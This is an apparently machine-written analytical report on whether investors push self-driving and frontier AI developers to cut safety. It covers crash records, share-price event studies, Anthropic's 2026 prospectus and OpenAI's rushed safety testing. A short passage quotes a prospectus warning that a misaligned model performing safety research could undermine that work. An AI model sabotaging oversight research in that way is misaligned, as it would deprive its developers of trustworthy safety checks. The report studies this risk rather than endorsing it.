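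Waymo also fell short of a launch promise. It had promised the public a driverless service in 2018, and it met that date by opening a service in December with human drivers still in the cars. It didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) contrasted Waymo's caution in San Francisco with Cruise's rush to expand across the country.

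This fits the idea that a rich parent company makes a developer more patient, but Cruise had a rich parent too. GM owned about four-fifths of Cruise and covered most of its costs, though Quinn Emanuel found that GM let Cruise run largely independently. Waymo had also started four years before Cruise, and its technology was probably better. A company that is ahead can be careful without falling behind, so Waymo's slower pace may be due as much to its lead as to Alphabet's money.

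Waymo first raised money from outside investors in 2020, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It raised more in 2021, 2024 and 2026. Expansion didn't speed up immediately, and the fastest growth came several years later, when paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025.

Waymo's injury record barely changed as the company grew. Its researchers estimated that over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, the estimate was about 80 percent. The researchers had changed their methods in between, so the small drop means little. These are the company's own studies, but they use crash reports that it must file with regulators.

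Other problems appeared as Waymo expanded. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, though it recalled its software in December. A more cautious company might have agreed to pause, but nothing public suggests that investors influenced the decision. Overall, outside money and faster growth do not seem to have made Waymo's cars much more dangerous per mile.

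### Tesla's promises and Aurora's delay

Tesla is the clearest case of a company using self-driving promises to attract investors. In April 2019, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Two days later, Tesla reported a quarterly loss of $702 million, and the following week it set out to raise about $2 billion by selling shares and bonds. On a call about the sale, Musk reportedly said self-driving could make Tesla a $500 billion company. In 2022, he said solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically nothing.

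Tesla's robotaxi service did not start until June 2025. It began with a few cars in part of Austin, which carried invited passengers and had a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Musk had promised a June launch without human supervision. Like Waymo in 2018, Tesla met its date by keeping a person in the car. In July, Musk said the service might reach half the US population by the end of the year. At the end of 2025, it covered only the Austin area and the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars had human drivers. In January 2026, Tesla began removing the employee from a few of its Austin cars.

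The robotaxi launch was therefore late and fairly cautious. Tesla had taken more risk with the driver-supervised software it sold to customers, the kind of product Google had abandoned. It began giving selected owners a test version called Full Self-Driving in 2020. In February 2023, it recalled more than 360,000 cars because the software could break traffic rules, for example by not fully stopping at a stop sign. Selling unfinished software brought in revenue and driving data while investors waited for robotaxis, though Musk's confidence in the technology could also explain the decision.

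Tesla's crash figures don't yet show how safe its robotaxis are. The company reported three crashes in Austin in July 2025, the service's first full month, and asked regulators to keep its descriptions of them confidential. The fleet had driven few miles, and the employees in the cars may have prevented other accidents. A comparison with Waymo's driverless miles could therefore make Tesla's robotaxis look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

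By the end of 2025, the stock market valued Tesla at more than $1 trillion, although it had sold fewer cars than the year before. In November, shareholders approved a pay package for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion if Tesla reached a series of targets. One was a million robotaxis in commercial operation, and none of the main operating targets was for safety. The package links investors to a manager's incentives much more directly than anything on record at Uber or Cruise. But shareholders approved it after the Austin launch, so it can only help explain what Tesla does after the vote.

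Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit in 2020, shows that a listed company can delay a launch even when that disappoints investors. Aurora develops driverless trucks. It had almost no revenue and depended on selling new shares. In 2021, it told investors that it would launch in late 2023, and it later moved the date to the end of 2024. In October 2024, it postponed the launch again, to April 2025, saying it needed more time to finish its safety checks. It had raised nearly $500 million that summer, so it could afford to wait.

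Aurora's first driverless trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, the company put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, though Aurora said this wasn't necessary for safety. The manufacturer could insist on extra caution because Aurora needed its trucks. Frontier AI developers depend on chipmakers and cloud companies in a similar way, but those suppliers earn more when developers train and sell more models.

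### Which cases fit investor pressure

Cruise best fits the claim that belief in a winner-take-most market weakens precautions. Its chief executive reportedly thought the first company into a city would keep the customers, and relaxed safety reviews to get there before Waymo. But the evidence shows only that a manager held this belief, not that investors did. GM's promises to shareholders probably made a slower expansion harder to accept, though some GM executives asked for more caution. SoftBank's milestone doesn't fit the timing of the later expansion, even though it looks like the most obvious form of investor pressure.

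Tesla's value depended heavily on investors believing in robotaxis, and Musk made his boldest promise about them shortly before Tesla raised money. This fits the idea that investors encourage bold promises, but the effect on safety is uncertain because the robotaxis arrived years late and with supervision. Investor pressure doesn't explain Uber's case well. Its managers cut a safety corner, but the best reporting attributes their haste to fear of a new chief executive. Aurora depended on investors and still delayed its launch, which is evidence against the simple claim that relying on investors makes companies cut safety corners. Waymo was patient before it took outside investment, which fits that claim, but its later record gives little sign that outside investors made it less safe.

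The choice of companies affects these conclusions. Uber and Cruise are well documented because their cars hurt people. A company that removed its second operator but happened not to hurt anyone would have had no NTSB report and perhaps no leaked emails. Looking mainly at crashes therefore misses companies that hurried without causing harm, and makes haste seem more dangerous than it usually is.

Companies that ran out of money are also easy to overlook. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, before it could show whether its slower approach would have succeeded. Waymo's caution looks wise in hindsight because the company survived, but it could wait so long largely because Alphabet kept funding it.

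The sources may also understate investors' influence. Engineers and safety drivers can describe what their bosses demanded, but they rarely attend board meetings or hear what investors tell the chief executive. If investors had pressed Khosrowshahi to show progress, Uber's engineers would have known only that he wanted a demonstration. The minutes of Uber's board from late 2017, or messages between Vogt and GM's finance staff before the Phoenix and Austin announcement, would be better evidence than risk-factor disclosures.

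## Whether share prices punish unsafe developers

Cruise lost its permits after a crash in 2023, and GM later gave up on the business, which had cost it more than $10 billion. Shareholders who fear losses like these may want a company to test its products, even if they also want it to launch first. But the falls in share price that researchers have measured after AI failures, cyberattacks and car recalls are mostly small or hard to distinguish from normal price changes, and a developer could easily lose more by launching late.

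### Having more to lose

A firm that expects large future profits has a reason to protect them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would supply good quality if customers can't check it before buying and no court enforces the firm's promises. A firm that secretly lowers its quality makes a one-time gain, but once customers find out, it loses their business for good. A firm therefore keeps its promises only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than that gain.

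Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year more than it needs to stay in business. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that income is worth about $10 billion today, so the firm won't give it up to gain $3 billion by cheating. If competition cuts the extra profit to $200 million a year, it is worth only $2 billion, and cheating pays. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms in a perfectly competitive market have no extra profit to lose, so they would always cheat if customers trusted them. By this reasoning, a market that one firm has already won could be safer than a crowded one.

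Economists have applied the same idea to banks. A bank's "charter value" is the amount by which its market value exceeds the value on its books, and its owners lose it if regulators close the bank. In 1990 Michael Keeley linked a decline in American banks' charter values to greater risk-taking. Banks with little charter value had less to lose, and deposit insurance passed part of any loss to the government. Later studies had mixed results. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which stronger competition can make banks choose safer loans, because thin profits bring them closer to failure. Competition still makes banks in that model less stable overall, because the thinner profits affect stability more than the safer loans do.

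Neither theory fits a race well. A developer that skips a test may improve its chance of winning the profits that an accident would endanger, so a larger prize raises both the reward for hurrying and the loss from an accident. In theory, then, a rich developer has a good reason not to skimp on testing to save money, but a weaker reason not to do so to save time.

Reputation also deters firms from lowering quality only if customers discover the problem and know which firm to blame. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer hears about cheating immediately. If news spreads slowly, or new customers keep arriving without having heard it, a firm gains more by cheating. If buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and each firm has less reason to maintain quality. For example, if a criminal used several chatbots to plan an attack, customers might distrust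 all of them.

Tsoy studies a related incentive in a market where one AI company supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, so each can lower its costs by giving its chatbot more safety training, and lower costs let it take customers from its rivals. Because each agency ignores what its rivals lose, together they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

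The company supplying the AI model may spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it has to bargain with each of them over its fee, so it collects only part of the benefit. In this theoretical model, a larger market generally raises safety spending, which fits the idea that firms with more at stake take more care. When more agencies compete, each wants less safety because it has fewer sales to protect, but the supplier has more reason to invest in it.

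Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, so the encouraging half of Tsoy's result applies mostly to their customers. The main model also has only one supplier, so it doesn't include a race between rivals. The model covers common mistakes that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

### How an event study works

To estimate what an accident costs a company, researchers usually carry out an event study, which compares the company's share price with what it would probably have done anyway. Chinchankar (2022), in *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard formula for the abnormal return, the part of a price change that the wider market does not explain:

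abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. β measures how strongly the share price follows the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the market falls 2 percent on the day of an accident, the share should fall 3 percent. If it falls 8 percent, the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the expected one, is −5 percent. News can leak early or take time to spread, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days.

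One abnormal return proves little, because a share that often moves 3 percent in a day for no obvious reason could fall 5 percent by chance. Averaging over 100 unrelated events makes the random error about a tenth as large, but accidents are sometimes related. If ten similar companies suffer cyberattacks in the same week, when investors are already nervous, their shares may fall together for reasons other than the attacks.

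Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that the benchmark index may also react to the news that researchers want to measure. If an accident at one developer cut the value of every AI company by 20 percent, a comparison with an index of AI companies would show no abnormal return. The method would therefore miss most of the damage from an accident that discredits the whole industry.

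A fall in share price also reflects only the part of an accident's cost that investors had not already expected. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion without an accident and $90 billion with one, and investors see a 40 percent chance of an accident. They will pay $96 billion beforehand. If the accident happens, the share price falls by about 6 percent, even though the accident makes the company worth 10 percent less than it would otherwise have been. A small fall can therefore mean that investors expected an accident or that they don't care about it.

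### Average losses after incidents

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the largest estimate for AI, an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04 percent. The study covers only five American firms, so one firm could account for most of that average. It would be about the same if one firm lost 90 percent of its value and the other four lost about 4 percent each. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, so some may have been in trouble for other reasons. Financial companies as a group lost only 0.13 percent over three days.

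Chinchankar examined the share prices of ten large American technology companies after news stories about biased AI and found no consistent, statistically significant reaction. The study is an undergraduate thesis with a small sample, and a real effect would be hard to detect at companies this big. A scandal that costs a $1 trillion company $1 billion should lower its share price by only 0.1 percent, which is much less than it moves on a typical day.

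Cyberattacks have a longer record. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, measured how share prices reacted over three days to incidents at listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by an average of about 0.89 percent, and the median loss for an American company was $123 million. The average fall was highly statistically significant by the usual test, but not once the researchers allowed for companies' shares moving together and for prices being more volatile around incidents.

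Some cyber incidents seem to cost more. Data breaches lowered a company's value by an average of 1.3 percent, and incidents at health companies lowered it by 5.21 percent. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, had no detectable effect of their own. This suggests that investors react more when an incident exposes sensitive information about other people, who may sue or leave. One earlier study that Celeny and colleagues review found that companies were worth 3.5 percent less a year after a data breach. A three-day window would miss a loss that builds up as customers leave.

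Car recalls are closer to physical harm. In *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan studied 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 and found no statistically significant abnormal return over windows of two or five days either side of the announcement. This was true in both economic growth and recession. But recalls often come after the first sign of a problem, so investors may already have heard about the fault. Recalls are also routine, and investors learn little about a company's care from one that fixes a minor part.

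### Do investors see the danger in advance?

Investors could reward caution by paying more for shares in careful companies before any accident, even if share prices barely moved after one. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, found some evidence of this after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They compared companies by their ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9 percent, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1 percent.

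The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and the ratings for data privacy and security explained it best. Options that insure investors against a crash in the share price became more expensive for the worst-rated companies. Analysts didn't change their earnings forecasts to match. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to worry about rare but serious AI failures. Badly rated companies also did worse when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which raised doubts about AI safety without revealing anything new about AI's capabilities.

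Later returns complicate this reading. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against the best-rated ones gained about 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret the gain as compensation for risk, since investors who fear a disaster pay less for a share and earn more if no disaster comes. But if investors had expected that much compensation, they should have cut the price by far more than 4 percent initially, so much of the gain was probably luck or had some other cause. Shareholders who ignored the ratings did very well in those two years, which would have given managers little reason to be careful.

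The study also excluded technology companies, because it was about businesses that use AI. Investors might judge AI developers differently, since their growth depends far more on having the best model.

Investors have little reason to look for dangers that never cost the company money, and companies don't have to list such dangers among their risk factors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told the SEC. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing.

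Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who was harmed. Their filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to news or democracy. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second.

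Allmendinger and colleagues studied disclosures, not costs, so an undisclosed incident may still have been expensive. They cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. This is to be expected if price falls measure surprise. The finding also means a company can soften the market's reaction by adding a warning to its filings, without making its product safer.

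### Four bad days

Individual cases are easier to picture than averages but harder to interpret. The table shows the change in share price minus the change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which is a simpler method than a full event study. All figures are rounded.

| Date | News that day | Company's shares | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2018 | The NTSB investigates a fatal Tesla crash | −8% | −2% | −6 points |
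| October 31, 2022 | TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, dismisses its chief executive | −46% | −1% | −45 points |
| February 8, 2023 | Alphabet's new chatbot, Bard, makes a mistake in an advertisement | −8% | −1% | −7 points |
| October 24, 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permit | −2% (GM) | +1% | −3 points |

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Crashes After Model X Fatality & Fire* attributed a drop of nearly 5 percent in Tesla's shares to the news that the NTSB was sending investigators, and the shares fell further before trading closed. At that point nobody outside the company knew whether the car had been driving itself, and investors were also worried about Tesla's finances and slow Model 3 production. How much of the drop was specific to Tesla also depends on the benchmark. The Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell about 3 percent that day. Part of that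 fall may have been a reaction to self-driving news, since Nvidia dropped nearly 8 percent after suspending its own road tests because of Uber's crash in Tempe.

TuSimple's fall was by far the largest but had the least to do with safety. One of its trucks had swerved into a highway barrier in Arizona that April, but the October collapse followed an investigation into whether the company had improperly shared technology with a Chinese-backed startup. The investigation left TuSimple without a permanent chief executive. Investors may have cared more about whether the company would survive than about whether its trucks were safe.

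The fall in GM's share price is the closest thing here to a penalty for a safety failure, and it was small. Cruise was only a modest part of GM's value, and on the same day GM also reported its quarterly results, withdrew its profit forecast and faced a growing strike. Five weeks later, GM's shares rose by about 9 percent when it announced a $10 billion share buyback and lower spending on Cruise. The buyback probably explains most of that rise, but shareholders evidently didn't object to Cruise slowing down.

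### The cost of looking behind

Alphabet's shares fell about as far as Tesla's, although nobody had been hurt. Google's chatbot, Bard, had wrongly credited a space telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. The loss is better explained by investors' fear that Google was losing its lead than by the error itself, because Microsoft had shown off a search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before.

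Google had announced Bard only two days earlier, under pressure from ChatGPT, so investors may have been punishing a rushed announcement as well as a weak product. A company that wanted to avoid the same reaction would check its advertisements more carefully, but it wouldn't necessarily check whether its model could help someone build a weapon, because a demonstration is unlikely to reveal that to investors.

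Other cases also suggest that share prices can fall more after signs of weakness than after signs of danger. Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek released its cheap model and eBay's fall after it narrowly missed an earnings forecast were each at least twice as large as Tesla's or Alphabet's. AI-related shares also fell after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. But these are famous falls, so they leave out the times when a weak product or a missed forecast didn't lower the share price.

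*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) makes a slightly more systematic comparison, using news from early 2026 about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Around February 24, trading roughly doubled in both service companies and a comparison group, but prices fell most for the companies whose revenue AI agents most directly threatened. Investors seem to have identified which companies were likely to fall behind instead of selling everything connected with AI. The paper presents this as an exploratory result from a few events.

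Investors, meanwhile, reward new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely companies' share prices followed worldwide growth in AI use. In the five days around model releases by leading developers, the shares that followed it most closely outperformed those that followed it least by 1.7 percent. After adjustment for other known influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9 percent and only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had a smaller effect.

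The study doesn't show how much a developer gains from its own launch. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during the study, which ended in April 2026, so the gains it measured went to other companies' shareholders. The 1.7 percent difference also isn't directly comparable to the 0.89 percent loss from a cyberattack, because the first is between two groups of companies and the second is at the company attacked. Still, the two results suggest that investors react to AI progress at least as readily as to ordinary security failures.

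### When a delay pays for itself

Whether a fall of 1 or 3 percent in the share price is enough to make a developer careful depends on how much caution costs. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could delay a launch to run tests that lower the chance of a serious incident from 15 to 5 percent. The delay would reduce the company's value by 1 percent, or $1 billion. If an incident would reduce it by 3 percent, or $3 billion, lowering the chance by 10 percentage points is worth $0.3 billion. Shareholders would be $0.7 billion better off without the tests.

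| Loss from an incident | Value of the tests | Result after the $1bn delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (about the average cyberattack) | $0.09bn | −$0.91bn |
| 3% | $0.3bn | −$0.7bn |
| 10% | $1bn | Break even |
| 21% (the five financial firms) | $2.1bn | +$1.1bn |

The loss from an accident has to reach 10 percent of the company's value before the tests are worth their cost to shareholders. In general, the break-even loss is the cost of the delay divided by the reduction in the probability of an accident. If the same tests caused a shorter delay that cost only 0.1 percent of the company's value, a loss of 1 percent would be enough. Cheap, quick tests can therefore make sense to shareholders even if investors barely react to accidents, but tests that cause long delays make sense only if the loss is much larger.

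Winner-take-most expectations raise the cost of delay. In the earlier example, the winner is worth $5 trillion and a loser $100 billion. A developer with a 30 percent chance of winning is therefore worth $1.57 trillion, and a delay that lowers this chance by one percentage point costs it $49 billion, or 3.1 percent of its value. If safety tests caused that delay and cut the risk of an incident by 10 percentage points, they would be worth running only if an incident would cost the developer at least 31 percent of its value. If first place were worth $1.5 trillion and second place $1.2 trillion, the same delay would cost 0.23 percent, and the tests would be worth running if an incident would cost at least 2.3 percent.

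The cost of an accident may also depend on the size of the prize. If customers left and the developer's chance of winning fell by 10 points, the accident would cost $490 billion in the first market and $30 billion in the second, and the tests would exactly break even in both. Winner-take-most expectations therefore weaken the fear of fines, lawsuits and repair bills, which stay the same size as the prize grows, but not the fear of losing ground to a rival. In the first market, a $10 billion fine would be 0.6 percent of the developer's value, far below the 31 percent loss at which the tests break even.

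So it matters whether customers would leave after an accident. Businesses can switch AI models easily, which should make an accident more expensive for the developer that caused it. But the harm may fall on people who aren't customers, and a business that is happy with its model may stay.

### Companies without a share price

OpenAI has no daily share price, and Anthropic had none until it listed in late 2026. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money or its shareholders sell some of their stakes. If an incident in March were followed by a funding round in August, the new price would also reflect five months of sales, new models and rivals' progress. Uber was still private when one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, so there was no share price reaction to measure.

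Many AI incidents involve companies like these. Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents and could not link 6,771 of them to any company registered with the SEC. OpenAI alone had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the unregistered companies with the most incidents. The incident databases rely on news coverage, so famous companies appear more often. A widely used product will also have more incidents even if it is no more dangerous.

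Private investors can still punish a careless developer by refusing to fund it or by demanding a lower price. They may know more than public shareholders, since they can question managers and see confidential results. But they can't easily sell on the day bad news breaks, and they may prefer to keep quiet about a problem that would lower the value of their own stake. Anthropic's listing means researchers can study a daily share price, though they will need many incidents to calculate a reliable average reaction.

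### Losses too large for a share price

Share prices do the least to deter the disasters that worry safety researchers most. Suppose that testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that the delay again costs a $100 billion company $1 billion. The tests would pay for themselves only if the catastrophe cost shareholders at least $200 billion, twice what the company is worth. Limited liability caps their loss at $100 billion, so the tests are worth at most $0.5 billion to them.

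If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the same tests are worth $50 billion to society. Shareholders who fully understood the danger but cared only about their investment in this company would still vote to skip them. Someone who owned shares in the whole economy would have more to lose and might vote to run them.

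## Funding, filings and release decisions at frontier AI companies

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to tell investors in writing about its rivals, its finances and the dangers of its technology. It told them that it depends on having the best models and that its safety work may not keep up with those models. Over the previous two years, frontier developers had shortened tests, loosened safety policies and published safety reports late. They have often cited competition as a reason, but nothing published so far shows that an investor asked for any of these decisions.

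### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the planned range and gave the company a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). The sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Including the extra shares its banks had an option to buy, investors paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares.

In its IPO prospectus, which has more than 90 pages on risks, Anthropic wrote that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It added that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mills connected this to pressure from public investors to outdo competitors, but that is Mills's interpretation, and the passage would be just as true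 of a company with no outside shareholders.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI, concluded that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over AI research. On this reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so, which presents prospective shareholders with the argument that a lead in AI research could become permanent. Companies therefore help create the expectation of a single winner as well as face it from investors. That expectation could later lead investors to see a slow quarter as a sign that the company has lost for good.

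Anthropic was open about the dangers of this plan. In passages quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights another admission, that Anthropic might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until after it had happened.

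Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10 it told investors that it had now met it, judging by its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this with a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, in which Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner thought both statements could be true, since one was about a single model and the other about where the research was heading.

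A company that leaves an important fact out of a prospectus risks being sued, so a listing can make a developer publish things it might have kept private. The news evidently didn't put investors off, since they paid more than the planned price eight days later. They may even have welcomed it, because faster research is a danger to the public but also a reason to expect better products.

Anthropic presented safety as both good and bad for its business. It warned that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could badly damage its business, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful. But in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it also wrote that the regulation it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlighted a related warning that the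 company's views on safety could make it a political target.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, its managers expected investors to dislike such sacrifices and adjusted what they wrote without being asked. That would be evidence that investor pressure affected what the company wrote, but not that it affected the company's testing.

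Some harms to the public barely appear in Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and no mention of the loss of workers' skills. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report periodically on how it has served people affected by its conduct, but Chakravorti described those reports as accounts of effort rather than results.

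### Fixed bills and founder control

Anthropic's largest source of financial pressure may be its commitments to suppliers. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The payments stretch over roughly two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, about two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

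Mills reported that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Customers don't have to make minimum payments and can reduce their usage quickly. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calculated that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage.

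Growth can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a weak run of models and an impressive one from OpenAI, though he also mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice. A company in this position has good reason to want its next model out soon, even if it expects three or four developers to share the market.

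But Anthropic can afford to delay a release. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and in November it raised another $107 billion, by Pejic's count. Together these would cover more than five years of its commitments, if spread evenly, without counting any revenue. The startup that had to launch within five months because it was running out of money is therefore a poor comparison. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for testing and the delay, so if it skips a test, the likely motive is fear of falling behind competitors.

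Public shareholders also have little formal power to hurry it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two barriers:

- The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters.
- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board.

An investor who bought every share offered in November still could not outvote the founders or replace most of the directors. Kedrosky's summary was that shareholders supplied capital but did not get control. Carpenter noticed that a guide for investors listed the founders' voting power among the risks of buying the stock.

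The trust would not necessarily stop a reckless launch. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule it with employees' support, and that it would run the company only after enough founders had left. He also considers it good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Many employees own shares, so those whose votes could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust may gain from a higher share price.

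### OpenAI's investors and its legal form

Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, reports that SpaceX listed in June 2026 with Musk's AI business inside it and that OpenAI's offering should follow in 2027. SpaceX shareholders also own a stake in its rockets and satellite internet, so those who dislike how the company tests its AI models can't sell only the AI part. OpenAI submitted its draft registration statement confidentially, so the public can't yet compare its warnings with Anthropic's.

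The listings were also a small race. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want two huge AI offerings at once. That advantage would come from the limited supply of capital, regardless of what customers did. But OpenAI let Anthropic go first, and investors were still generous to Anthropic five months after SpaceX's listing, so the advantage was probably smaller than the analysts feared.

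The best-documented case of investors changing a frontier developer is OpenAI's change of legal form. Until 2025, OpenAI capped the profit its investors could make, and anything above the cap went to its nonprofit parent. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (December 2024), the company wrote that investors providing money on the scale it needed wanted "conventional equity". When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round, it kept the right to invest much less if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October.

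This was staged financing with a deadline, and it worked. The condition is also consistent with investors expecting an enormous prize, because a cap on profits costs an investor nothing unless the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. For example, an investor who puts in $1 billion with returns capped at $20 billion has no reason to mind the cap if they expect the stake to be worth $5 billion, but will want it removed if they think the stake could be worth $100 billion. But the condition was about who would receive OpenAI's profits. SoftBank didn't publicly ask for a launch date or for less testing, and there is no public evidence that the new structure changed OpenAI's launch dates or testing.

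### Shorter tests and looser policies

OpenAI staff have twice described safety tests being rushed to meet a launch date. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that the safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o in May 2024. One person said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. It announced the model a day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date because of a rival.

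In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which Semafor summarized, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check o3, which OpenAI released that April. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4. Eight people familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI tried to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

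Automation could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools. This is fairly good evidence that outsiders checked o3 less thoroughly than they would have with more time. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition and did not describe any investor demands.

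Four days after that report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its riskiest models need. A new clause allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

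Without these conditions, any careless rival could have released OpenAI from its promises, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions were met. Some formal race models predict that one reckless firm can lead others to lower their standards, and this clause gives OpenAI a procedure for doing so, at least in part. The clause refers only to other developers, not to investors.

Google and xAI have been late with safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and about three weeks later published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at an international summit in Seoul.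 Google said it was keeping its commitments.

xAI had promised a finished safety framework by May 10, 2025, but let the date pass without comment, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). It released Grok 4 in July and published a model card only in August, along with the framework. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release. A late report doesn't prove that a developer skipped tests. It does mean that millions of people used the model before outsiders could see what the tests had found.

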